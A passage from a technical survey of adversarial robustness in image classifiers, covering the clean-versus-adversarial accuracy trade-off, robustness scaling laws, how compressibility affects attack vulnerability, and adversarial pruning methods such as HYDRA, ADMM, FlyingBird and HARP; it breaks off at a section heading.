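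With 96% clean accuracy, $a$ can be at most 0.8, which limits adversarial accuracy to 76%. With 99% clean accuracy, the limit is 19%. Attacked inputs with a wrong first feature cannot raise these limits, because classifying them correctly lowers clean accuracy by far more than it raises adversarial accuracy. In general, a clean error of $\delta$ allows an adversarial accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$. More training data would not raise the limit, which comes from the distribution itself.

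Real images may contain similar weak features. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found that ordinary training gave weight even to features that correlate weakly with the label, while adversarial training ignored the weakest ones. This result may not carry over to deep networks trained on photographs.

### Splitting adversarial error in two

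Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write adversarial error as a sum:

$$E_{adv} = E_{clean} + E_{bdy}.$$

The boundary error $E_{bdy}$ is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within the perturbation budget of its decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. Most of its failures under attack are therefore on images that it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

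Zhang and colleagues turn the two parts into a training loss called TRADES:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\{ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_\theta(x_i')\big) \Big\}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's output $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the clean image with its output for the altered image $x_i'$, and is large when a permitted change alters the answer. Minimising the second term pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The weight $\beta$ (which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$) sets the balance between the two terms, and plain adversarial training has no such weight.

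Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small standard classifier, on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights. They attacked each network with twenty steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Seven of the results were:

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
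| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Each increase in the weight raises adversarial accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. The trade-off is much worse at high weights than at low ones. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 raises adversarial accuracy by 11.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8, while going from 4 to 5 raises adversarial accuracy by 0.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2. The size of the conflict also depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the whole sweep lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raises adversarial accuracy by 4.6 points.

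### The argument that the conflict is not inherent

The two classes overlap in the problem Tsipras and colleagues studied. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether classes of real images also overlap. It measured the smallest l-infinity distance between any two training images with different labels, leaving out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

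| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Perturbation budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.180 | 0.005 |

If two images are more than twice the attack budget apart, no attack within the budget can turn both into the same image. In all four datasets, training images of different classes are farther apart than this, although the margin is smaller for SVHN, where the smallest distance is 0.094 and twice the budget is 0.062. The smallest distances from test images to training images of another class are slightly larger in every dataset.

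Yang and colleagues then prove that when classes are separated in this way, a classifier can achieve perfect clean and adversarial accuracy by assigning each input to the class that contains the nearest possible picture. If CIFAR-10's measured distances held for every possible picture, an attacked image would lie within 0.031 of a picture in its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any picture in another, so the classifier would be right before and after the attack. They conclude that the conflict comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

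The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but it is hard to build because it needs the distance to every picture that a class could contain, and a training set holds only a sample. A new photograph of a cat may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a training photograph of a dog than to any training photograph of a cat. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured the datasets and not the distributions behind them, and that curated benchmarks leave out much of the difficulty of real use.

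### Limited data and imperfect training

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a construction in which an accurate and robust classifier exists but is very hard to learn. Each input has $d$ coordinates, and the sign of the last one always gives the label, so a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy is easy to find. If an attacker can flip that sign, a robust classifier has to use the other $d-1$ coordinates, where each corner of a hypercube can have either label. With 30 such coordinates there are about a billion corners, and learning the labels of some gives no information about the rest.

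Real networks show a milder form of the same difficulty. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. It had enough capacity to fit the training data but generalized poorly. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the adversarial accuracy of the TRADES network at $\beta = 6$ from 48.58% to 52.32% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With plain adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered adversarial accuracy by 0.4 points.

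Changing the loss can also raise both accuracies. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports a loss that beats TRADES on CIFAR-100 by 2.54 points of clean accuracy and 1.12 points of adversarial accuracy, with the same network and no extra data. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also reports gains in both over plain adversarial training. Older training methods therefore caused some of the measured conflict, but these gains are small compared with the gap that remains.

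### How large the gap is now

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared ordinary networks with 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The most robust model on each dataset scored as follows.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
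|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

An attack therefore still lowers the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model by 18 points and that of the best ImageNet model by 17. Both models also have lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary network, but this gap overstates the effect of robustness because the best ordinary networks have different designs. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. More than half of the CIFAR-10 matches were only approximate, but the exact matches gave a similar average gap of 7.9 points. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may not reflect later progress.

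Generated training images have helped narrow the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a very large network on 500 million CIFAR-10 samples, with about seven generated images for every real one. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous record for adversarial accuracy was about 71%. A network they trained on generated images alone reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% adversarial accuracy.

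In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) train a classifier on up to 50 million images generated by diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. They also train the classifier's internal features to resemble those of the diffusion model. They report higher clean and adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

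More data probably cannot close the gap completely, because some attacked images no longer show what their label says. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team, together with OpenAI's GPT-4, tried to classify the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their best network got wrong. From the results, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because the labelled object was unrecognisable or the picture now seemed to show something else. They estimate that people would correctly classify only about 90% of the full attacked test set. The study is small, but it shows a weakness in the argument from class separation, because an altered horse can be far from every deer in the dataset and still look like a deer to a person.

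### What a smaller network adds

A small network may be unable to fit the clean and altered images together, even when a larger one can achieve both kinds of accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST and attacked both with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1.

| Training | Smaller, clean | Smaller, adversarial | Larger, clean | Larger, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
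| Ordinary | 99.20% | 59.83% | 99.51% | 86.01% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 99.26% | 96.60% | 99.58% | 98.10% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 3$ | 98.96% | 96.66% | 99.57% | 98.54% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 97.54% | 93.68% | 99.59% | 98.73% |

In the larger network, raising the weight $\beta$ increases adversarial accuracy and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. In the smaller one, raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 lowers both, so the model with $\beta = 3$ dominates. Accuracy on the training images also fell, to 97.50%, which suggests that the smaller network lacks capacity rather than generalises poorly. A search that trains every compressed network with the same $\beta$ can therefore underestimate how well the small ones can perform.

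On CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy falls more than clean accuracy as networks get smaller. With $\beta = 1$, Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 has 1.6 points less clean accuracy and 4.5 points less adversarial accuracy than the much larger WRN-34-10. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tests ImageNet classifiers that show the same pattern. Swin-L, with 196.5 million weights, has 79.7% clean and 62.3% adversarial accuracy, while ResNet-101, with 44.5 million, has 71.0% and 42.2%. The two networks also differ in design and length of training, so size explains only part of the difference.

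More training data can partly make up for a network's smaller size. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights on more images than the previous CIFAR-10 record holder, which has 267 million weights, using about as much training computation. The smaller network reached 71.59% adversarial accuracy, about one point higher than the larger one, and needs less than a third of the FLOPs per image.

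## Why adversarial accuracy costs computation

A network that resists attack has to learn a more complicated function than one that only labels clean images. An ordinary classifier needs a decision boundary that separates training images of different classes. A robust classifier also has to keep that boundary outside a small box around every image, because the attacker may move the image to any point in the box. The boundary therefore has to bend more, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

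On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network (two filters in the first layer, four in the second, then 64 fully connected units) and repeatedly doubled its size. Ordinary training could make even a small network accurate, but after PGD adversarial training the small networks gave the same answer for every image. That answer is right for about one digit in ten and no attack can change it, so a network too small to do better can settle on it. The loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew. It also fell on CIFAR-10 when they made a standard network ten times wider, but widening a convolution's input and output tenfold multiplies its FLOPs by a hundred.

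### How accuracy grows with size, data and training

Bartoldson and colleagues put numbers on the relationship. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images each, and fitted a formula to the loss on test images:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48.$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the loss is TRADES, which mixes performance on clean and attacked images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows, but the third does not shrink. These constants apply when the generated images match real ones perfectly. For images from the best generator in the study, the fitted third term rises to 0.56 and the 9.89 falls to about 7.5.

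A second fit converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to come out about one point higher than AutoAttack:

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

With unlimited weights and unlimited perfect data, the loss would be 0.48 and adversarial accuracy about 90%. With unlimited images from the best generator, adversarial accuracy would be about 84%. Even with perfect data, reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ FLOPs of training, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

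The first term gives the accuracy that a network loses by being small:

| Weights | FLOPs per image | Accuracy lost to network size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.9 billion | 10.5 points |
| 30 million | 8.7 billion | 8.0 points |
| 100 million | 29 billion | 6.0 points |
| 300 million | 87 billion | 4.6 points |

The FLOPs column is based on the computation used in training, about 7,822 FLOPs per weight per image. An adversarial training step takes 27 times the computation of a forward pass (one ordinary use of the network), so a forward pass takes about 290 FLOPs per weight. Cutting the network from 100 million weights to 10 million therefore reduces FLOPs by 90%, and it lowers accuracy by about 4.4 points.

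The real loss is probably larger. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded runs with fewer than 100 million weights and more than 10 million good images from the fit, because small networks underfitted such datasets and did worse than the formula predicted. Including those runs barely changed the constants, but the formula still overestimates how well small networks do when trained on a lot of data, and those are the networks a designer would want.

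Adversarial training also takes more computation. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and an adversarial step takes nine times as much as an ordinary one, mostly because of its ten PGD steps.

The formula also shows how far more training data can make up for a smaller network. Each training budget has a best split between network size and number of images. Halving the network from that best size, and adding enough images to keep the loss the same, raises the training computation by only about 10%. With the rounded constants above, however, a network a quarter of the best size needs about twice the training computation, and one an eighth of the size needs about eight times as much. Below roughly a twentieth of the best size, no number of images can keep the loss the same, because more data can at most reduce the second term to zero. Training happens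 once, but the network uses FLOPs every time it runs, so moderate shrinking is often worth the extra training.

Newer work also finds that size helps, but in settings that are hard to compare with this one. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits the attack success rate of many image models, in percent, as $141.18 - 13.39 \log_{10} N$, where $N$ is the number of weights, so each tenfold increase in weights lowers the rate by 13.4 points. This rate is an average that covers random noise, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than an attack that follows the network's gradients. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studies language models under text attacks and finds that the computation adversarial training needs to bring attack success down to 10% grows as scale to the power of about 0.55 to 0.66, which is less than proportionally. Each round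 of training takes more computation for a larger model, but the model needs fewer examples.

### How compression can make a layer more sensitive

The scaling law describes networks that differ only in size. Compression may also change the weights in a way that helps an attacker, according to *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025).

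A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, which stretches some directions of the input more than others. The singular values of $W$ are its stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is the operator norm $\|W\|_2$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch the length of any input. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ measures the total size of the weights. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or equivalently of the squared singular values.

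A layer is easy to compress if a few singular values dominate, because two much thinner layers can then replace it with little error. But if the total size stays the same, those few values have to be large. For a layer with $h$ inputs and $h$ outputs, Barsbey and colleagues prove that

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon_\sigma}{1-\beta_\sigma} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h}}{k_\sigma} \cdot \|W\|_F.$$

The terms have these meanings:

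- $k_\sigma$ is the number of singular values counted as dominant. The fewer there are, the higher the bound.
- $\epsilon_\sigma$ is the share of the sum of all singular values that lies outside the dominant ones. It has nothing to do with the perturbation budget. A larger remainder lowers the bound.
- $\beta_\sigma$ measures the spread among the dominant values. It is 0 if they are all equal, and 0.5 if the smallest of them is half the largest, which doubles the bound.
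- $\sqrt{h}$ comes from a general inequality between the sum of $h$ numbers and the square root of the sum of their squares.
- $\|W\|_F$ accounts for scale, since doubling every weight doubles both sides.

If a layer with $h = 64$ and a Frobenius norm of 8 has 64 equal singular values, each is 1, because 64 squares of 1 add up to $8^2$. The layer then stretches no input by more than a factor of 1, and the bound is also $\frac{\sqrt{64}}{64} \times 8 = 1$. If only four singular values are non-zero and they are equal, each is 4, because four squares of 16 add up to 64. An attacker who pushes the input along one of those four directions gets four times the effect. The bound is now $\frac{\sqrt{64}}{4} \times 8 = 16$, four times the true value. It is too large because the factor $\sqrt{h}$ is right only when all $h$ values are equal. With four equal values, replacing $\sqrt{h}$ with $\sqrt{4}$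 would make the bound exactly 4.

The l-infinity attacks used in most tests require a different operator norm. If an attacker can change every input by up to a fixed amount, the output whose weights have the largest sum of absolute values can change most. Each output's weights form a row of $W$, so the norm is the largest row sum of absolute values. Structured pruning removes whole rows, and a layer is easy to prune this way if a few rows dominate. The layers below all have 64 rows of 64 weights and a Frobenius norm of 8, with the non-zero weights all equal in size.

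| Non-zero rows | Non-zero weights per row | Largest row sum |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 8 |
| 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |

Concentrating the weight in four rows multiplies the largest row sum by four, while scattering zeros through each row halves it. The bound that Barsbey and colleagues prove for this norm also rises with structured sparsity and falls with unstructured sparsity.

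How much an attack grows also depends on how successive layers interact. If the first layer stretches an attack along a direction that the second layer shrinks almost to zero, the attack fades. Barsbey and colleagues therefore multiply the layer bounds by alignment factors, each at most about 1, that measure how well the strong directions of neighbouring layers line up. The product limits how far an attack can move the network's internal representation of an image, and so how much the loss can rise.

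### What the experiments found

In the simplest test, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They used a penalty that concentrated the singular values in a few large ones, and reset the Frobenius norm to a fixed value at every step so that only the concentration could change. As the penalty grew, the network kept its clean accuracy under heavier compression, but its adversarial accuracy fell dramatically. The attacks aligned with the few dominant directions, as the theory predicts, and moved the internal representation further relative to its original size.

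Concentration in a few rows or a few singular values also lowered adversarial accuracy in larger networks, including fully connected networks and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the pattern held under AutoAttack. The clearest figures come from Swin, a transformer that had ordinary training on ImageNet and was then trained further on the house numbers of SVHN, with a penalty that favoured a few strong rows. Going from no penalty to the strongest one lowered clean accuracy only from 88.9% to 87.5%, but it lowered adversarial accuracy at a quarter of the usual budget from 38.4% to 8.3%.

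Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attacked images making up half of each batch and a perturbation budget of 8/255. This raised adversarial accuracy at every level of compressibility, but it still fell as the network became more compressible, in almost the same pattern as without adversarial training.

They then pruned two adversarially trained networks, one ordinary and one trained to be compressible. The ordinary network had higher clean and adversarial accuracy before pruning, and no pruned version of the compressible network matched it. But as they removed more filters, the ordinary network quickly lost both kinds of accuracy, while the compressible one kept considerably more. Training a network to be compressible therefore lowers its adversarial accuracy before pruning, but can leave it more accurate than an ordinary network at high pruning rates.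 Keeping the strongest filters closer to one another in size during training reduced the loss of adversarial accuracy.

Increasing the Frobenius norm of the weights made networks easier to attack one image at a time, but only increasing compressibility also made them vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, where the same change to the pixels fools the network on many images. This is consistent with the explanation that compressibility concentrates the weights' strength in a few directions, since those directions are the same for every image.

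### Where the argument is weak

An upper bound on a network's sensitivity is poor evidence of vulnerability, because the bound may rise while the sensitivity stays the same. In a two-class test on MNIST, the bound was about ten times the measured rise in loss under attack, although the two were closely correlated (0.947).

Barsbey and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which is better evidence for a single layer:

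$$\|W\|_2 \ge \sqrt{\frac{1 - h\,\epsilon_\sigma^2}{k_\sigma}}\; \|W\|_F.$$

For four equal singular values and no remainder, the bound gives $\sqrt{1/4} \times 8 = 4$, which is the exact stretch. A layer of a given size that concentrates its weight in a few directions must therefore stretch some input strongly. The bound is uninformative once the remainder is too large (above an eighth when $h = 64$). It also covers only one layer, and a strong direction in one layer harms the network only if later layers pass it on. The measured alignment between layers showed no consistent trend as compressibility rose.

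Both bounds are relative to the Frobenius norm, which compression can change. Removing 60 singular values from the layer with 64 singular values of 1 lowers its Frobenius norm from 8 to 2 but leaves its largest singular value at 1. Deleting weak rows likewise leaves the largest row sum unchanged. Cutting small parts from fixed weights therefore does not raise the operator norm. The operator norm rises when training concentrates the weights while keeping their Frobenius norm high, either with a penalty before pruning or in further training afterwards.

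Pruning fixed weights can still lower adversarial accuracy, because it weakens the layer's response to the clean image while an attack along a surviving strong direction has the same effect as before. A smaller attack may then change the network's answer. Barsbey and colleagues also found that fine-tuning after pruning made adversarial accuracy fall much faster than clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning used attacked images.

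### When sparsity helps

Other researchers have found that removing weights can make a network harder to attack. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2018 theorem by Guo and colleagues about the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function can change per unit of change in its input. If the correct class scores 2 higher than the next one, and that lead can change by at most 10 per unit of change in the input, then a change smaller than 0.2 cannot alter the answer. In general, the safe distance is the lead divided by its Lipschitz constant, so a smaller constant gives a larger safe distance for the same lead.

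Guo and colleagues showed that when weights are removed at random, an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant falls steadily as the share removed rises. The theorem does not cover the correct class's lead over the runner-up, which may also shrink. In practice, pruning removes the smallest weights instead of random ones, and these contribute least to the constant. The result therefore gives a reason why sparsity could improve adversarial accuracy, but not an estimate of how much.

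Feng and colleagues argue that the benefit reverses at high sparsity because of the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Heavy unstructured pruning can leave a row or column of a weight matrix all zeros, which makes the smallest singular value zero and the condition number infinite. They add a training penalty that keeps the condition number low, and report that it significantly improves adversarial accuracy at high pruning rates on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

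The penalty may work, but the explanation is incomplete. An all-zero row gives a layer an infinite condition number. Deleting that row can make the condition number finite without changing the function the network computes or how easy it is to attack. A high condition number allows a large relative change in the output but does not guarantee one. The largest singular value or row sum more directly measures what an attacker can do.

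The findings of Barsbey and colleagues are compatible with a benefit from moderate sparsity. With an ordinary penalty on whole rows, the adversarial accuracy of their ResNet-18 first rose slightly, because the penalty also shrank the weights overall, and then fell as the harm from row concentration outweighed this gain. A penalty on individual weights, which scatters zeros, offset the harm from row concentration under l-infinity attacks, but it didn't help when the concentration was in the singular values. Scattered zeros also save little time on ordinary processors.

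### Getting more from the same FLOPs

The adversarial accuracy of a network of a given size also depends on how it was trained. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a narrow ResNet-18 and widens it during adversarial training. Each of the network's eight blocks begins with a quarter of its usual internal channels. At regular intervals, the method multiplies one block's internal width by $4^{1/10}$, so ten such steps bring a block to standard width. It picks the block whose outputs on attacked images vary in the most independent directions per internal channel, a sign that the block has too few channels. The new channels start with output weights of zero, so the network computes the same function just after it grows.

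GRAPE also uses a stabilising term in the loss, which smooths training around the most vulnerable images. Ye and colleagues tested GRAPE's parts separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using 20-step PGD. FLOPs and weights are relative to the standard ResNet-18.

| Training | FLOPs | Weights | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
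| Guided growth only | 0.996 | 0.748 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Stabilising term only | 1.000 | 1.000 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Stabilising term, growth in a fixed order | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| GRAPE | 1.009 | 0.786 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

GRAPE raises adversarial accuracy by 5.24 points with 21.4% fewer weights. The stabilising term alone gives 4.35 of those points without changing the network. Growing the blocks in a fixed order adds 0.47, and choosing which block to grow adds another 0.42. The table gives one figure for each method and no variation between runs, so the last two gains could be due to chance.

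GRAPE's network has fewer weights but needs nearly the same number of FLOPs, because GRAPE put more of its channels in the early blocks, where the feature maps are large and each weight is used in more operations. For someone who cares about speed, the only gain is accuracy.

Ye and colleagues leave AutoAttack testing to future work. Their stabilising term, which supplies most of the gain, alters the loss surface that PGD has to climb. If the surface becomes harder to climb, PGD may find fewer adversarial examples even though the network is no more robust. AutoAttack would help check for this because it includes an attack that uses no gradients. Until someone runs it, the 56.94% is best read as an upper estimate.

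If most of the gain survives, part of the computation that adversarial accuracy appears to require is due to the training method. By the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, a network the size of ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, would need roughly ten times as many weights to gain 4.35 points. The comparison is rough because the law describes networks trained on millions of generated images with a different loss. Still, a change in training that leaves FLOPs unchanged appears to help as much as a very large increase in size.

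Compressing a network may still reduce its accuracy, even with better training. Better training may improve large networks as much as small ones, which would leave the accuracy gap between them unchanged. The gap narrows only if small networks gain more. Ye and colleagues tested one size of network, so their results cannot distinguish the two cases.

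## Pruning a robust network to a fixed size

Adversarial training often fails when the network is very small, so a designer who needs a small robust network can instead prune a large one that already resists attack. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) compared both methods on MNIST. Adversarial training of their narrowest network gave 11.35% accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The network gave every image the same label, a failure Mądry and colleagues also saw. When they started from a network four times as wide and pruned it to the narrow one's size during adversarial training, it reached 96.22% clean and 89.41% adversarial accuracy.

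Pruning means choosing a mask $m$, a list with one entry per weight, where 1 keeps the weight and 0 deletes it. If the network has $N$ weights and the target sparsity is $s$, the mask may keep at most $k = N(1-s)$ of them. Piras and colleagues write the adversarial pruning problem as

$$m^* \in \arg\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta \odot m,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i).$$

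Here $\|m\|_0$ counts the ones in the mask, and $\theta \odot m$ is the network with the deleted weights set to zero. Ordinary pruning has the same constraint but uses the loss on clean images.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a real network. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and the number of ways to keep 1% of them has more than 260,000 digits. Gradient descent does not apply directly either, because each mask entry must be 0 or 1 and cannot change in small steps. Robust networks also have fewer weights that are easy to remove. Ye and colleagues found that an adversarially trained VGG-16 has fewer weights near zero than an ordinarily trained one.

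Practical methods therefore solve an easier problem, and they differ in when they prune. Of the 26 methods that Piras and colleagues surveyed, 15 prune a trained network and then fine-tune it by training the remaining weights a little more. Six look for a sparse network first and then train it, and five prune during training. Each run produces one network at one sparsity.

### HYDRA

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, in *HYDRA*, give every weight a second number, an importance score, and train the scores while the weights stay fixed. The method has five steps:

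1. Train the full network with adversarial training.
2. Give each weight a starting score. This is the weight divided by the largest absolute weight in its layer, times $\sqrt{6/f}$, where $f$ is the number of weights in one filter. With 3×3 filters and 64 input channels, $f$ is 576, so the layer's largest weight starts with a score of about 0.10.
3. For each batch of attacked images, run the network using only the weights with the largest scores (in absolute value). Then use the gradient of the loss to update every score, including those of the weights left out.
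4. Fix the mask that keeps the weights with the largest final scores.
5. Fine-tune those weights with adversarial training, starting from their values in step 1.

In the third step, the true gradient of the loss with respect to a score is zero, because a small change in the score usually leaves the mask unchanged. HYDRA instead updates the score using the gradient with respect to the mask entry, as if the two were the same number. A deleted weight can therefore return if restoring it would lower the loss.

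The starting scores matter as much as the training. Sehwag and colleagues pruned a VGG-16 that had 82.7% clean and 51.9% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA reached 73.2% and 41.7%, while deleting the smallest weights gave 63.2% and 34.1%. With random starting scores, the same procedure reached about 66% and 37% at 99% sparsity, and at 90% sparsity it did worse than deleting the smallest weights.

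### The ADMM approach

Ye and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general technique for splitting a hard problem into two easier ones. It keeps two copies of the weights in each layer. The first copy, $\theta$, can take any values and has to do well on attacked images. The second, $z$, has to be sparse. A third set of numbers, $u$, accumulates the disagreement between them. ADMM repeats three steps:

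1. Train $\theta$ on attacked images, adding the penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - z + u\|^2$, which pulls $\theta$ towards $z - u$.
2. Set $z$ to the closest sparse version of $\theta + u$, which means keeping its $k$ largest entries and replacing the rest with zero.
3. Add $\theta - z$ to $u$.

In an invented example, a layer has weights $(0.9, -0.5, 0.3, 0.1)$ and may keep two of them. The sparse copy is $(0.9, -0.5, 0, 0)$ and the accumulated disagreement is $(0, 0, 0.3, 0.1)$. In the next round, the penalty pulls the third weight harder, towards −0.3 instead of 0. If the weight is important, shrinking it would raise the adversarial loss, so it may stay at 0.3. Then $\theta + u$ is $(0.9, -0.5, 0.6, 0.2)$, and the third weight replaces the second in the sparse copy. The adversarial loss can thus change the mask, even though the mask is chosen only by weight magnitude.

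By the end, the weights outside the mask should be close to zero, so deleting them does little harm. ADMM is not guaranteed to find the best mask, because the loss is not convex. It can do structured pruning if its second step instead keeps the filters with the largest sums of squares. Sehwag and colleagues compared ADMM with HYDRA on the same dense VGG-16. The two were nearly equal at 90% sparsity, but at 99% HYDRA reached 59.9% clean and 37.9% adversarial accuracy, compared with 55.2% and 34.1% for ADMM.

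### FlyingBird

*Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents FlyingBird, which starts from a random sparse mask and adversarially trains only the sparse network, never the full one. Every 2,000 training steps, it deletes the smallest remaining weights by absolute value and adds back an equal number of missing weights, starting them at zero. It picks the missing weights with the largest gradients, because moving those away from zero would reduce the loss fastest. The share of weights replaced starts at 50% and shrinks during training, so the mask gradually stabilizes.

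On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues tested ResNet-18 with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The dense network had 81.15% clean and 51.10% adversarial accuracy. FlyingBird reached 80.55% and 51.62% at 80% sparsity, and 79.62% and 50.97% at 90%. The 90%-sparse network keeps 10% of the weights but needs 18% of the dense network's FLOPs, because its remaining weights are concentrated in layers that use each weight many times. Training also takes 18% of the dense network's FLOPs, though scattered zeros save little time on ordinary processors.

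Part of the benefit is that the sparse network overfits less. As training continued, the dense network's adversarial accuracy on test images fell from a peak of 51.10% to 43.61%, while the 90%-sparse network's fell only from 50.97% to 48.10%. Having fewer weights does not explain the result by itself, since a narrower dense network with as many weights as the sparse one peaked at 46.81%.

A variant, FlyingBird+, also adjusts the sparsity. It deletes more weights when the gap between training and test performance widens, and restores more when the validation loss stops improving. Starting from 80% sparsity, it reached 80.74% clean accuracy and 51.70% adversarial accuracy, at least matching FlyingBird on both with half the FLOPs.

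### HARP

HYDRA and the ADMM approach remove the same share of weights from every layer. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, let training decide the shares as well. Their method, HARP, gives each weight a score, as HYDRA does, and gives each layer $l$ a trainable number $r_l$ called its quota. The quota determines the share of the layer's weights that the mask keeps:

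$$a_l = a_{min} + (1 - a_{min})\,\sigma(r_l).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The minimum $a_{min}$ is a tenth of the target share for the whole network, which prevents HARP from deleting an entire layer. The mask keeps the highest-scoring weights up to that share.

HARP adjusts scores and quotas together to minimise the adversarial loss plus a penalty on size:

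$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \gamma \max\left\{\frac{\text{weights kept}}{\text{weights allowed}} - 1,\; 0\right\}.$$

If the target is 1% of the weights and the network still has 10%, the penalty is 9. It is zero once the network reaches the target, so it doesn't shrink the network further. HARP starts with the same share of weights in every layer and a small $\gamma$, so the adversarial loss dominates at first. It then raises $\gamma$ in steps until the network is small enough, and holds $\gamma$ fixed while the adversarial loss redistributes the remaining weights. This takes 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning takes another 100. The penalty counts weights, so it doesn't favor deleting the weights that require the most FLOPs.

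### TwinRep and PwoA

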